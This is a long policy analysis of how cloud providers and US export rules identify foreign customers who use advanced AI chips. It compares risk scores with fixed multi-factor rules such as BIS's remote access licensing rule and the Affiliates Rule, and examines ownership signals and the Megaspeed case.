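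This is much looser than a weighted score. A provider could ask for more documents from accounts opened online with a prepaid card than from accounts opened through a sales team. But the rule would not have required it to rate individual customers, and there were no bands, weights or list of factors for doing so. The check was whether the customer was who it claimed to be, so a barred buyer that gave its real name and owners would pass.

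The flexibility came partly from industry requests. The Department had received 21 comments on an earlier notice in 2021, and some commenters asked for risk-based approaches so that providers could adapt to new threats. Other commenters doubted that identity checks would work at all, because skilled attackers would get around them.

Some parts of the proposal would still have been useful to anyone building a score. Providers would have had to update their programs every year, report how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer's identity, and keep customer records for two years after an account was closed or last used. The Department also asked whether providers should send it their "red flags", which it defined as patterns or activities that point to possible malicious cyber activity. It asked which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a large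 model with dangerous capabilities.

The proposal also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict accounts from a particular country or person after considering several factors. For a country, these were evidence that attackers had obtained US cloud services there, how much malicious activity came from it, and whether US investigators could get legal help there. The proposal again set no weights for these factors.

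The proposal's status is unclear, and no final rule seems to have followed. Its legal basis has also shrunk, because on 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. That order was the source of the duty to report foreign customers who train large models and of the specific instructions about foreign resellers. The identity checks and the power to restrict accounts came from Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which relies on emergency economic powers.

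The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term, so the Department could probably still finalize the identity checks. A reporting duty for large training runs would need a new legal basis. The position of resellers is less certain, because the 2021 order mentions people who sublet cloud services, and the Department might be able to base a narrower duty on that.

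BIS took a different approach in May 2025, when it published guidance for companies that supply advanced chips, listing red flags for customers and data centers that might be diverting them. One is that the customer never received such chips before October 2022, when the US first restricted them. Another is that a data center can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run what it is ordering. BIS also advised suppliers to check a new customer's ownership, including whether the customer has a parent company in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

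These are several of the factors that a score would use, but the list has no weights and no total. Under US export rules, a supplier that sees a red flag must investigate and resolve it before going ahead. One unresolved flag is enough to stop a sale, and four flags with good explanations have no effect on it. This works well for a data center without enough electricity, which is strange enough to need an explanation. It works less well for the date in October 2022, because Kestrel would raise that flag, but so would a cancer hospital that bought its first AI server last year. A score could treat the date as weak evidence, worth a few points, while a list can only include it or leave it out.

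### Setting weights without many confirmed cases

The main technical objection to scoring cloud customers is that providers have very few confirmed cases to learn the weights from. Lenders can fit a logistic model because thousands of borrowers default every year and lenders find out about all of them, whereas a cloud provider doesn't find out about a barred buyer that hides successfully.

A common rule of thumb in statistics calls for at least ten confirmed cases for each weight in a logistic model. A score with five factors would therefore need about 50 confirmed barred buyers. If two customers in 1,000 are barred buyers, a provider would have to investigate 25,000 customers thoroughly to find that many. Pooling cases from several companies would help, but the antitrust worries that hamper the search for split accounts would hamper pooling too.

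The few cases a provider has are also a biased sample. If its staff only investigate customers with Chinese shareholders, all the barred buyers they find will have Chinese shareholders. A model trained on these cases will give ownership a high weight, and the staff will then look even harder at the same customers. They will miss a barred buyer that hides behind a nominee in Dubai, so that case will never enter the data.

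Supporters of scoring can reply that experts can set the weights instead of deriving them from data, as they do in many banks, and that the provider can test and revise them later. Some evidence suggests that rough weights are good enough. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that a sum with equal weights often predicts nearly as well as one with statistically fitted weights, provided that each factor points in the right direction. But he studied outcomes like students' grades, where data is plentiful and nobody is trying to game the model. Kestrel's jump between bands also shows that rough weights can work well on average and still give an arbitrary result in an individual case.

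Providers can test expert-set weights in several ways. They can score companies that prosecutors have caught and see whether they fall in the high band. They can ask a security firm to open accounts through shell companies and see how those accounts score. They can also shift each weight slightly and count how many customers change bands, which costs nothing and shows how many ratings depend on a guess.

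The most informative test is to run a full check on a random sample of low-band customers, since this finds barred buyers that the score misses, but it is slow. If a provider checks 300 low-band customers and finds no barred buyers, it can be about 95% confident that they make up less than 1% of the band. But barred buyers may be only 0.2% of all its customers, so this result is very weak evidence that the score works. Lowering the upper limit to 0.2% would take about 1,500 checks that find no barred buyers.

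How serious this problem is depends on which customers the score is meant to find. Providers probably have the most cases of attackers, because they regularly close accounts for abuse. A thorough check can often establish whether a customer is a barred buyer, so confirmed cases should accumulate over the years if somebody collects them. Undisclosed developers are so few that a provider might never confirm one. Any weights for finding them will remain expert judgment, and the provider will have almost no way of learning that the weights are wrong.

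## The case for a fixed rule that combines several factors

Most of the trouble with scores comes from the weights, and a fixed multi-factor rule has no weights. Someone still has to choose the conditions and any thresholds, but doesn't have to decide how many points a shareholder in Shenzhen should add.

The remote access rule works this way. Reduced to its logic, it requires a license from BIS when all of the following holds:

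advanced AI chips AND a foreign data center AND more than 12 million aggregate TPP AND a customer tied to Macau or Country Group D:5 AND knowledge AND NOT a recommender system

Kestrel Imaging, the invented company whose risk band changed with the weights, rents 400 H100s. That is 6.3 million TPP, about half the limit, and its 30% shareholder in Shenzhen isn't its parent. Renting to Kestrel therefore requires no license under this rule, however ownership and workload are weighted. The retailer's 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million TPP, but it has no parent in a listed country, so this rule doesn't flag it as the volume tier wrongly did. The rule also doesn't cover the secret laboratory in California. It is meant for barred buyers, and a regulator would need another rule to find undisclosed developers.

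A rule that requires several conditions together covers fewer customers than a rule that requires only one of them. Suppose that 50 of a provider's 1,000 customers rent more than 12 million TPP and 40 have an ultimate parent in a listed country. If the two conditions are independent, only about two customers meet both.

The drawback of a fixed rule is that a customer is exempt if it fails to meet even one condition. In a score, a low value on one factor only reduces the total, so a customer that narrowly misses on three factors, and would be exempt under a fixed rule, can still end up in the high band. Each condition in a fixed rule therefore has to be one whose absence the regulator would accept as sufficient reason to exempt a customer.

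Under a fixed rule, a provider can tell a customer exactly which facts brought it under the rule, and the customer can dispute those facts one at a time. Two providers that know the same facts should reach the same answer. This matters a good deal for a legal duty that carries penalties, because it is hard to punish a provider for choosing the wrong weight in a score.

### The conditions in order

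The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication while BIS was still collecting comments. It adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rulebook for exports of sensitive technology. BIS (2026) announced it as a way to keep companies from getting around the existing chip restrictions by renting in third countries.

The rule covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory. The EAR lists the covered goods mainly under codes 3A090 and 4A090. This is the easiest condition to check because data center operators know what they have installed. The rule still covers chips built into a foreign-made server. Exporters can normally ignore a small share of US content in a foreign product, but not if they know about the restricted use.

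The text covers data centers in any country except the United States. As National Law Review (2026) points out, chips in a US data center have not been exported, so the text does not cover a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s in Virginia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that foreign data centers run by US companies are not exempt. An American provider could therefore need a license to serve a customer from a data center in Tokyo but not from one in Virginia.

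The volume condition is more than 12 million aggregate TPP, at one data center or across "linked" ones. Data centers count as linked if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. BIS did not convert the limit into numbers of chips, so National Law Review did:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
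|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Because the rule uses TPP, it doesn't need a separate condition for chip quality. 223 of the newest chips in the table count for as much as 758 older ones. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, at less than half of what companies could have exported as a small order without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule, the 2025 framework that BIS has rescinded.

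The conditions include no minimum rental period, so a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for one day exceeds the limit. Another Chinese company that rents 757 for a year stays below it, even though it does about 345 times as much computing.

The next condition is that the data center is providing the compute "to or for" a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The list of countries needs checking, because National Law Review counts 22 in the group, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24.

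The word "for" extends the condition beyond the company that signs the contract. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), it includes a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a listed company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. A Dutch software firm that rents 800 H100s to build a model for a bank in Beijing would meet the condition even if it had no Chinese shareholders. It is less clear how much "providing" covers, and the condition might include any AI developer with a large Chinese client.

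The supplier must also have "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable.

Finally, the rule excludes compute that goes only to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks the next clip in a video app. BIS reasons that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users, and a system that generates new content doesn't qualify. A Chinese shopping site could rank its products on 800 H100s, but it would lose the exclusion if the same system also wrote the product descriptions.

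The supplier has to report each use of this exclusion to BIS, with the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks it carried out. Only one condition concerns workload, and it is probably the hardest to verify, because a provider normally can't see what runs on its chips and would often have to rely on what the customer says.

### Knowledge and missing information

A knowledge condition can miss suppliers who know little because they ask no questions. In a note to section 744.24, BIS therefore expects a supplier to collect enough information about a foreign data center's KYC checks to show that the supplier lacks knowledge. Those checks must cover whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers.

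Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data center in Germany. It asks who the customers are and who owns them. Under this rule, if the answers reveal no restricted use, it can ship without a license, but it must tell the buyer in writing that a later change to restricted use would need authorization from BIS.

The German operator might refuse to answer, or might rent half its chips to a reseller that won't name its own customers. Under the note, either is a red flag, and the manufacturer is presumed to have knowledge. Before shipping, the manufacturer must either resolve the red flag, perhaps by getting the reseller's records, or apply for a license.

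A customer that refused to name its owners got the highest ownership reading in the Kestrel score. This rule goes further, because missing information can bring a sale under it even when nobody has shown that any customer is Chinese or that anyone rents more than 12 million TPP. That removes the incentive to avoid asking, but it also burdens data centers whose records are merely poor. Katten warns that an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" can trigger the license requirement even in an allied country.

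The supplier's checks apply at the time of sale, and the duty then passes to whoever holds the chips. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a "transfer (in-country)", a term that normally describes goods changing hands within a foreign country. The company that has the chips when the use changes needs a license, even if the chips don't move and it had no part in importing them.

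Data centers that were already serving listed companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that applying by then is not enough. An operator could apply in November and still have to cut off a customer in February because BIS hasn't decided. An operator that keeps serving the customer without a license faces unspecified "future export restrictions".

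### Three rentals

A company with its headquarters in China rents 800 H100s at one data center in Japan to train a language model. The aggregate TPP is

800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600

which is above the limit. The chips are on the list, the data center is foreign and the customer has its headquarters in a D:5 country. If the Japanese operator knows all this, it needs a license. No one has to weigh anything. The company could escape this particular rule by giving up 43 chips, since 757 H100s come to 11,984,824.

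The company could also spread its work over several sites. If three unconnected data centers each rented it 700 H100s, it would have 2,100 chips without any site exceeding the limit. As with any split, this is easier for a company that runs finished models than for one that trains a large model.

In the second case, two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at the same data center. Each has access to 7,916,000 TPP, and together they have 15,832,000. The operator needs a license only if it has to add the two rentals together, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find the rule unclear on whether it does.

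BIS's own wording could mean that compute is counted for each company separately or for all covered companies together. Its explanation of the new control refers to compute for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in others. Katten describes the trigger as access for a single company and advises data centers to track compute "per customer group", meaning a company and its affiliates. WilmerHale's summary counts covered companies' access at a data center, which sounds more like a combined total.

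If each company counts separately toward the limit, a data center could rent 757 H100s to each of 100 Chinese companies, 75,700 chips in all, without a license under section 744.24. If they count together, a Chinese start-up that rents eight chips could push the data center over the limit because of what other tenants are renting. Whether the start-up's rental needed a license would then depend on companies it has never heard of, and the fixed rule would lose much of its predictability.

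The purpose of the rule also leaves open whether to count two companies together or separately. Two companies that don't cooperate can't train one large model on their combined 1,000 chips, which favors counting them separately. But BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models, and 1,000 chips can run models equally well for one company or two. Separate counting would also benefit a company that rents through two shell companies, so the operator would have to establish that the companies are unrelated.

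The third customer is a Singapore company that rents 800 H100s in Japan. A Shanghai company owns 49% of it and the Singaporean founder owns 51%. The customer is headquartered in Singapore, and a minority shareholder is not normally a parent, so on a plain reading of the customer condition, the operator needs no license.

This becomes much less certain if the other 51% belongs to thirty small investors and the Shanghai company appoints most of the board. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the wording on KYC checks appears to make control as well as ownership relevant to identifying the ultimate parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and says the license requirement covers customers "owned or controlled by" persons in listed countries. On that reading, the Shanghai company's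 power over the board could be enough to bring the customer under the requirement.

The operator has to find out about the 49% stake anyway, because its KYC checks must cover direct and indirect ownership. If it never asks who appoints the board, its chip supplier may not have enough information to rebut the presumption of knowledge. And if the Singapore company trains a model for its Shanghai shareholder, the rule applies however the shares are split, because it covers training done "for" such a party.

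### The older 50 percent test

The Chinese company that cut its rental to 757 chips may still face another control. Since 17 November 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR has required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement covers these entities' subsidiaries in other countries, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

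In the introduction to the November rule, BIS explains that "for an entity" also covers remote users. An export counts if a listed company is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center, where primary means using more than 50 percent of the data center's total compute. BIS mentions no minimum number of chips.

The two tests can give different results. The company with 757 H100s meets the older test in a data center with 1,000 of them, where it uses 75.7 percent of the compute, but meets neither test in one with 2,000, where it uses just under 38 percent. A Chinese company with 60 of the 100 H100s in a data center is a primary user, although its chips add up to less than a twelfth of the 12 million limit.

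The tests can miss a data center that serves only Chinese companies. If the two companies with 500 H100s each use a data center with exactly 1,000 chips, each uses 50 percent, so neither uses more than 50 percent. If the 12 million limit also applies to each company separately, the data center would need no license under either test.

Many lawyers dislike the way BIS introduced this reading. BIS says the 2023 control always had this meaning, and it invites companies that broke it to report themselves. National Law Review ridicules this as a retroactive prohibition, since companies had set up their rental businesses believing they were legal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules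 "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

Unclear conditions weaken one of the main arguments for fixed rules, which is that customers and providers can predict the result. The phrase "for an entity", for example, turned out three years later to include a percentage test. A regulator can avoid this problem by stating the percentage in the rule.

### Where judgment comes back

The 12 million limit is exact, but the 90-day provision for existing services instead covers data centers providing a "significant volume" of compute, which the rule doesn't define. According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to regard anything above the 12 million limit as significant, and Katten and Jones Day describe the provision as if the limit applied. If they are right, a data center that already rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company can ignore the deadline. A cautious operator might apply anyway, because guessing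 wrong could mean losing access to new chips.

The exclusion for recommender systems has a similar problem. The rule excludes these systems from the license requirement, but Katten found a passage in BIS's introduction that gives data centers serving them only 90 days before they need a license. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

Meeting every condition only triggers a license requirement, and BIS decides each application case by case. Direct sales of advanced chips to companies in the listed countries mostly face a presumption of denial, so the review for renting is formally more lenient. It is also less predictable, because two data centers with identical Chinese customers will both have to apply, but one could get a license and the other could be refused.

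BIS can also add cases itself. Under what export lawyers call an "is informed" provision, it can notify a company that particular items need a license because of an unacceptable risk that they will be put to the restricted use. This lets BIS require a license in the cases of the customer with 757 chips and the three unlinked data centers. It is a sensible way to handle near misses, but it subjects the notified companies to a rule they could not have looked up beforehand.

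Data centers and their suppliers make most of the daily judgments. They have to decide whether a shareholder with 49% is really in control, whether two tenants belong to the same group, and how much information is enough. A provider would face the same questions when scoring a customer's ownership. A fixed rule determines what follows from the answers, and it limits BIS's own discretion to customers that have already met the conditions and those it names in a notice.

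Katten, for example, advises data centers to screen customers and beneficial owners, ask customers to state what they will use the chips for, and use contracts that ban resale to listed companies and include rights to audit, suspend and terminate. It also advises having staff escalate any large customer with a connection to a listed country before accepting it. These steps amount to enhanced due diligence, and they start well before anyone knows whether the customer meets all the conditions.

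The same BIS document also contains a simpler fixed rule. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. A supplier can apply this rule without knowing anything about the data center's customers. The rule therefore also stops shipments to data centers with no Chinese customers until BIS approves them.

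### The January 2026 conditions

BIS had already combined several conditions earlier in the year, for a different purpose. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, BIS now reviews sales of certain less powerful AI chips to China case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. Previously, it presumed that it would refuse such sales.

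Some of these conditions protect American supply. According to the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. Other conditions concern who will use the chips. The Chinese recipient must have "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures that prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and the sale must not violate the separate controls on particular users and uses.

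PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that exporters must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. An independent US laboratory must confirm the chips' technical capabilities.

The January list therefore gives BIS the users' names before the chips leave, and PolicyRisk mentions no minimum volume. Under the November rule, the data center and the supplier keep most of the customer information and produce it if BIS asks. Inclusion on the January list also depends on a user's location as well as its parent. A French company's office in Shanghai would be on the list, but the November customer condition depends on where the customer is headquartered and would normally leave that office out.

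The two sets of conditions also create opposite incentives. An exporter wants to meet all of the January conditions, because failing one means losing the more favorable review. The November conditions lead to a burden, so a customer can avoid the rule by failing just one, for example by renting 757 chips or bringing in a majority shareholder from Singapore. A regulator worried about evasion therefore has a reason to prefer the January form, in which the company has to prove that it qualifies. But that form works only where a company already has to ask for permission. If BIS applied it to cloud rentals in general, every customer, including the retailer, would have to prove that it was harmless.

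### BIS's authority and the first reactions

BIS may not have the power to enforce all of this. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS had advised cloud companies that computing services were outside the EAR because the provider doesn't ship goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale sees the new rule as a significant exception to that advice and an apparent expansion of BIS's authority.

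The Remote Access Security Act would have addressed the question directly by letting the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through cloud services. BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought the law had to change. The bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November 2026. A company challenging the rule could ask why BIS sought a power from Congress that it now claims it already had. BIS could answer that agencies often support bills that merely remove doubt.

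Because of the rule's form, BIS has a better argument for some parts than for others. A license for shipping chips to a data center is a control on exporting goods, even if it depends on what the data center will do with them. BIS's position is weaker when the chips have been in Japan for two years and only the tenant changes, since it then has to argue that a change of use is a transfer. For existing services, WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't even identify which prohibition the required license would lift.

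BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that government agencies were also divided over whether to issue it.

Law firms that advise chip and cloud companies responded within days. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls the rule the most significant expansion of advanced-computing export controls under the Trump administration so far and expects the data center provisions to be onerous in practice. Holland & Knight also sees a significant new burden for companies throughout the supply chain. Katten is less concerned and thinks most projects outside both the listed countries and the five with new license requirements can keep buying US chips for ordinary customers. It expects the main question to be who those customers are.

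These firms write for the companies that will bear the costs, so they have reason to point out every ambiguity and recommend caution. But several independently have trouble with the same passages, and the gap about adding customers together is plain in the text. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of aggregation as subjects for public comment. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before existing services need their licenses.

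## What location and ownership reveal

Both the remote access rule and the score for Kestrel Imaging depend on where a customer is and who owns it. A sign-up form might ask only for a country, but a provider can check at least eight separate facts about location and ownership, which may point to different countries.

Suppose that Kestrel, the invented medical-imaging company, has its office in Singapore but is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. It pays from a bank account in Hong Kong, contractors in Vietnam log in to its servers, and a Shenzhen fund owns 30% of it. A cloud provider could record any of these five places as Kestrel's location. The remote access rule depends on where a company is headquartered, which a bank account doesn't change. The Hong Kong account might still look alarming because US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes.

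### Eight separate signals

| Signal | Where the provider can check it | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Its own login records, matched to a database of IP addresses | Within minutes, if the user connects from elsewhere |
| Billing address | Invoices, and the country of the bank or card issuer | When the customer changes banks or moves its accounts department |
| Place of incorporation | Certificate of incorporation, company register | Rarely |
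| Headquarters | Annual reports, leases, where senior managers work | Over months or years, often without any filing |
| Ultimate parent | Registers and accounts at every level of the ownership chain | With a sale at any level |
| Minority shareholding | Share registers, stock exchange filings, the customer's own records | With each funding round |
| Board control | Registers of directors, and shareholder agreements if the customer shares them | After any shareholders' meeting |
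| State ties | Official lists, annual reports of state-owned shareholders | Lists can be a year old, and informal ties may never appear |

Collecting a customer's network address takes the provider almost no effort, since it arrives with every login. But the address locates the connection rather than the company. A large firm may send all its traffic through one gateway, an engineer may be traveling, and anyone can route a connection through another country. The provider has reason to ask a customer about a login from Shanghai, but can infer almost nothing from one from Singapore.

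A billing address is somewhat better, because a bank has usually checked who holds the account. It still only identifies the company that pays, which could be an affiliate or a reseller.

A customer's place of incorporation is easy to verify but nearly useless for finding barred buyers, because a Chinese company can set up a Singapore subsidiary within days, and many do. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) describes Chinese firms that open offices in Singapore to reduce their exposure to US-China tension, a reason many law-abiding companies would share.

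Under US export law, where a company is headquartered therefore matters even if it is incorporated elsewhere, although for about a year exporters weren't sure that this was still true. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of the 2023 headquarters requirement to a different section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, some exporters thought the older requirement no longer applied either. BIS said in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it still applied, but until further notice let legitimate data center operators keep using chips they already had.

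A company's headquarters are harder to verify than its place of incorporation. A company can have its legal seat in one country, its chief executive in another and most of its engineers in a third, and few registers record which of these is the real headquarters.

To find the ultimate parent, the provider looks up the customer's shareholder, then that company's shareholder, and so on to the top of the chain. The search stops if the provider can't see one of the registers it needs. Many offshore registers don't publish shareholders, and in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to registers of beneficial owners. Banks kept their access because the law obliges them to check owners, but a cloud provider may first have to show a legitimate interest.

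Directors' names are public in many countries, but the right to appoint them usually comes from a private shareholder agreement. A provider that wants to know who controls a board therefore has to ask the customer for the agreement.

State ties are the vaguest of the eight, and providers must mostly rely on governments' lists. The US Defense Department must publish a list of "Chinese military companies" and revise it at least once a year. According to the Federal Register notice for the June 2026 edition, a company qualifies only if it operates directly or indirectly in the United States. The list would omit a supplier to the Chinese army that does no business in America, so absence from it is weak reassurance for a data center in Malaysia.

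### Chinese companies, foreign data centers

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to measure how much computing capacity companies use outside the country where they are headquartered. In October 2026 it estimated that China would get about 24% of its computing capacity through remote access to overseas data centers by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report. IFP put about three-quarters of that rented capacity in Southeast Asia and thought the rented share of China's capacity could reach 31% by the end of 2027.

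ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, gives the totals behind these percentages in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. China has about 4.6 million in 2026, of which it rents about 1 million abroad. For 2027 the figures are 8.8 million and 2.8 million. The rented shares are therefore 22% and 32%, close enough to the published shares given the rounding.

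IFP counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity available through foreign cloud platforms. This resembles the supply-side method in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every chip China has obtained rather than work backward from the compute that Chinese models need. Legal imports leave customs records, but smuggled chips don't, and cloud rental contracts are mostly private, so the estimates for smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity must be rough.

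Estimates of how much of its compute China accesses remotely are rough. In April 2026, ChinaTalk put the share at more than a third. By November, it had used a new model and lowered the estimate to about a fifth, according to its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. China's actual use of foreign data centers is very unlikely to have changed that much in seven months, so most of the difference probably comes from the method.

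Even a fifth is a large share. A provider in Malaysia can't assume that its customers are Malaysian, and a rule based on where the chips are would miss all this capacity. But these figures don't show that Chinese customers are hiding. UA.News reports that TikTok's parent company uses data center capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, and a provider can learn that the company is Chinese without tracing an IP address. The estimates also measure capacity, not the number of customers, so a few well-known companies could account for most of it.

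### Percentage tests and the Affiliates Rule

A customer's minority shareholder has no special significance until a regulator sets an ownership threshold. BIS set one in its Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025.

Until then, a subsidiary that wasn't itself on the Entity List escaped the list's restrictions, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. The Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 percent. The stakes can be direct or indirect, and stakes held by several listed parties are added together, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The rule applies the same test to owners on the US list of military end users and to some sanctioned owners.

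For indirect stakes, the rule treats a company as restricted once its restricted ownership reaches 50 percent. It then counts that company's stakes in other companies in full, rather than multiplying the percentages down the chain. In the table, A and B are on the Entity List and H is an unlisted holding company.

| Who owns the customer | Share that counts | Covered? | Listed firms' economic share |
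|---|---|---|---|
| A 30%, B 25%, founders 45% | 55% | Yes | 55% |
| A 49%, founders 51% | 49% | No | 49% |
| H 50%, founders 50%; A owns 60% of H | 50% | Yes | 30% |
| H 100%; A owns 49% of H | 0% | No | 49% |

A's economic share is 30% (0.60 × 0.50) in the third case, where the customer is restricted, and 49% (0.49 × 1.00) in the fourth, where the customer is not restricted. If a listed company owned a customer through three levels of exactly 50% each, its economic share would be only 12.5%, but the rule would still apply to the customer.

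Shares are counted this way because a majority owner can normally decide what its subsidiary does with all the shares it holds, including the part other investors paid for. According to National Law Review, the test depends on ownership, not control. If A holds 49% and appoints most of the board, the rule doesn't automatically apply, though such ties may still call for closer checks. The rule also excludes American companies, even if a listed party owns all of them.

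When several listed firms together own at least 50 percent of a customer, the customer is subject to the strictest requirements that apply to any of them. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) points out that this holds even if the owner with the strictest requirements has the smaller stake. In the first case, B's 25 percent stake could determine how BIS treats the whole company.

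Under the rule, if an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a company but doesn't know how much, it must find out or apply for a license. BIS calls this warning sign Red Flag 29. A stake of unknown size can therefore stop a sale even if it is only 10%, which would have no automatic effect if the exporter knew the size.

This standard is hard to apply using public records. Registers of beneficial owners often start at 25%, the same level that Egan and Heim proposed for cloud customers. Three listed companies with 20% each would together own 60% without any reaching that level. The exporter would have to see the customer's full list of shareholders and check each name.

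The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals. Lowenstein Sandler's *BIS Rule Requiring Expanded Diligence Further Postponed Until January 2027* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to extend the truce, and that BIS then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. These changes had little to do with whether the test identifies the right companies, but a provider that built its customer tiers around the 50 percent line would have had to revise them in response to the trade negotiations.

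BIS estimated that the first year of suspension would save exporters 245 license applications. That figure leaves out most of the work, because exporters have to look into the owners of many foreign customers to find the few that need a license.

For cloud providers, the rule is mainly an example to follow or avoid. It governs exports and applies to listed parties wherever they are based, so it doesn't cover an unlisted company in Beijing.

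### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that became one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that US authorities were investigating whether it had helped Chinese customers get controlled Nvidia chips, according to *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* says Megaspeed allegedly made the chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China.

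These accusations differ because sending the chips to China without a license would have broken US export rules, while many companies thought until November 2026 that renting them to Chinese customers from Malaysia was legal. Financial Express' *What is Megaspeed?*, citing the New York Times, names Alibaba as one of Megaspeed's customers, which by itself does not prove that the chips were diverted.

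If Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Megaspeed would have needed licenses for its chips even if they never left Malaysia. Thairath Online, citing Bloomberg, reports that the US inquiry covers the company's ownership structure.

The owner listed in company records depends on the date. This timeline combines filings and press accounts in Khaleej Times, Financial Express and The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*.

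| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The company is incorporated as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming group |
| March 2023 | It becomes Megaspeed International. Huang Le Limited takes ownership, and Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, becomes managing director |
| November 2023 | Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed the month before, becomes the sole shareholder. Huang leaves the post, and a Singaporean becomes director |
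| Four days after the ownership change | Nvidia makes Megaspeed an official cloud partner |
| April 2026 | Swiftdata changes its registered address |

A supplier that looked up Megaspeed in December 2023 would have found a Singapore company with a Singapore parent and a Singaporean director. Neither company was on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule would not have applied on these facts even if it had existed. Older records showed a Chinese origin and two changes of owner within a year, and a provider that stores only the latest answer would lose that history.

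The records do not establish who ultimately benefits from Swiftdata. Financial Express describes the Singaporean director as Megaspeed's owner, but The Straits Times found Swiftdata listed as the holder of all 10 million Megaspeed shares. It also found that he is Swiftdata's sole director, which does not establish that he owns the company.

When The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, an interior design firm occupied the unit. The firm said it had been there for more than four years and didn't know Swiftdata. The same person was company secretary to both firms, which might explain the shared address. A register search would have confirmed the address, so only a visit or a phone call would have revealed the problem.

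Megaspeed's accounts gave more reason for questions than its shareholders did. Its assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its liabilities rose from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion. Creditors, possibly lenders, suppliers or customers paying in advance, had therefore financed nearly all of the growth. A percentage ownership test ignores creditors, although one owed billions could have more influence over a company than its shareholder. However, auditors had approved the accounts without reservations, and fast growth on borrowed money is common among companies that rent out AI chips.

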